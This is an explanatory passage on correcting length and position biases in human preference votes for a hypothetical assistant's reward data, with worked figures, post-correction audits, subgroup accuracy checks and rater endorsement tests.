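A hypothetical company has 200 raters who compare replies to questions about health, law and everyday life. For most questions, the company wants the votes to reflect which reply is more useful to the person asking. For questions about what the law should be, it wants them to reflect what the country's public would want an assistant to say. An analyst finds three patterns in the votes and tests each one.

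| Pattern in the votes | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| On advice questions, 100 extra words add 0.5 to the log-odds of winning | Compare short replies with padded and detailed versions | Padded versions win 55% of the time and detailed ones 62%. When raters know that the padding adds nothing, they choose it 50% of the time |
| The reply shown first wins 58% of the time | Show the same pairs in the opposite order | The reply shown first again wins 58% of the time |
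| On assisted dying, 60% choose the reply that stresses the patient's right to decide, and 40% the one that stresses the risk of pressure | Ask the same raters two weeks later, then clarify the question and review their reasons | Raters reverse 8% of their choices, while two random raters disagree 48% of the time. The split stays at 60–40 |

To correct for length on advice questions, the company subtracts the 0.2 per 100 words that comes from repetition, because repetition does not help the person asking and raters stop favouring it once they know about it. The company keeps the other 0.3, which comes from a preference for relevant detail, because that detail does help.

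Order can't make a reply more useful, so the company removes the whole order effect, which adds about 0.32 to the log-odds that the first reply wins. If a reply wins 70% of the time when it comes first and 55% when it comes second, it would win about 63% with no order effect. For new data, the company shows each pair in both orders equally often, so it no longer has to rely on an estimate of the effect.

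The company leaves the split over assisted dying uncorrected. Stable differences between raters account for 40 of the 48 percentage points of disagreement, and raters on both sides understand the question the same way and stand by their reasons. The review found a few replies that misstated the current law, so the company corrects those and collects new votes on them.

Because the 200 raters are not a representative sample of the public, the developer does not train the assistant to give the majority's answer. It marks the question as unresolved, keeps the individual votes and commissions a representative survey. Until the results arrive, the assistant presents both positions.

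The length correction could have distorted this last result. Suppose the reply that stresses the risk of pressure is usually 100 words longer. Dropping the whole length term would reduce its estimated support from 40% to 29%, and even the smaller correction would reduce it to 35%. But padding tests on these questions found no effect, so the reply's support did not come from its length. The company therefore applies the length correction only to the kind of question on which it tested that correction.

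### Checks after correction

The first check is to repeat the controlled edits on new pairs that were not used to estimate the correction. In the audit, the corrected scores should give a padded version a 50% chance of being preferred over the short original, and a detailed version about a 57% chance. If the company had dropped the whole length term, those chances would have been 43% and 50%. Together, these two lower results would show that the correction went too far, whereas a developer who tested only padding might take the 43% as proof that it had worked.

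Edits should also cover cues that the correction did not target, such as jargon, flattery and confidence. For a reward model, the developer then needs to check what kind of writing the corrected scores encourage. One way that takes little compute is to have a language model write many replies to each prompt and keep the highest-scoring one. Lamparth and colleagues recommend doing this, or a full training run, with at least two different starting models, and reporting changes in length, confidence, flattery and correctness.

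Averages can hide harm to a group, so the developer should also compare how well the scores predict each group's votes before and after the correction. Suppose a quarter of raters like detailed answers:

| Raters | Votes predicted correctly before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Like detail (25%) | 70% | 61% |
| Everyone else (75%) | 66% | 69% |
| All raters | 67% | 67% |

The overall figure is unchanged, but the correction has made the scores worse for the people who like detail. The developer should reconsider the correction if the target is what raters want. If the target is accuracy, the drop may be harmless, and trusted labels are the better test. Xu and colleagues suggest also measuring minority regret, which is how much worse off a minority is with the shared model than with the best model for that group.

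It also makes sense to ask raters whether they endorse the changed rankings. This need not take many votes, because only some results change. In the French data, the raw and formatting-adjusted ratings implied different winners in 5.3% of comparisons. The developer can show new raters a sample of the pairs whose winner changed and give them any relevant facts the original raters lacked, without saying which response the correction favours.

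If informed raters mostly choose the new winner, the correction has probably removed something they regard as a mistake. If they choose the old winner in, say, 60% of the changed pairs, it has probably removed something they value, and the developer should weaken the correction or restrict it to certain kinds of question. The developer can do this only if it has kept the original votes and a record of every adjustment.
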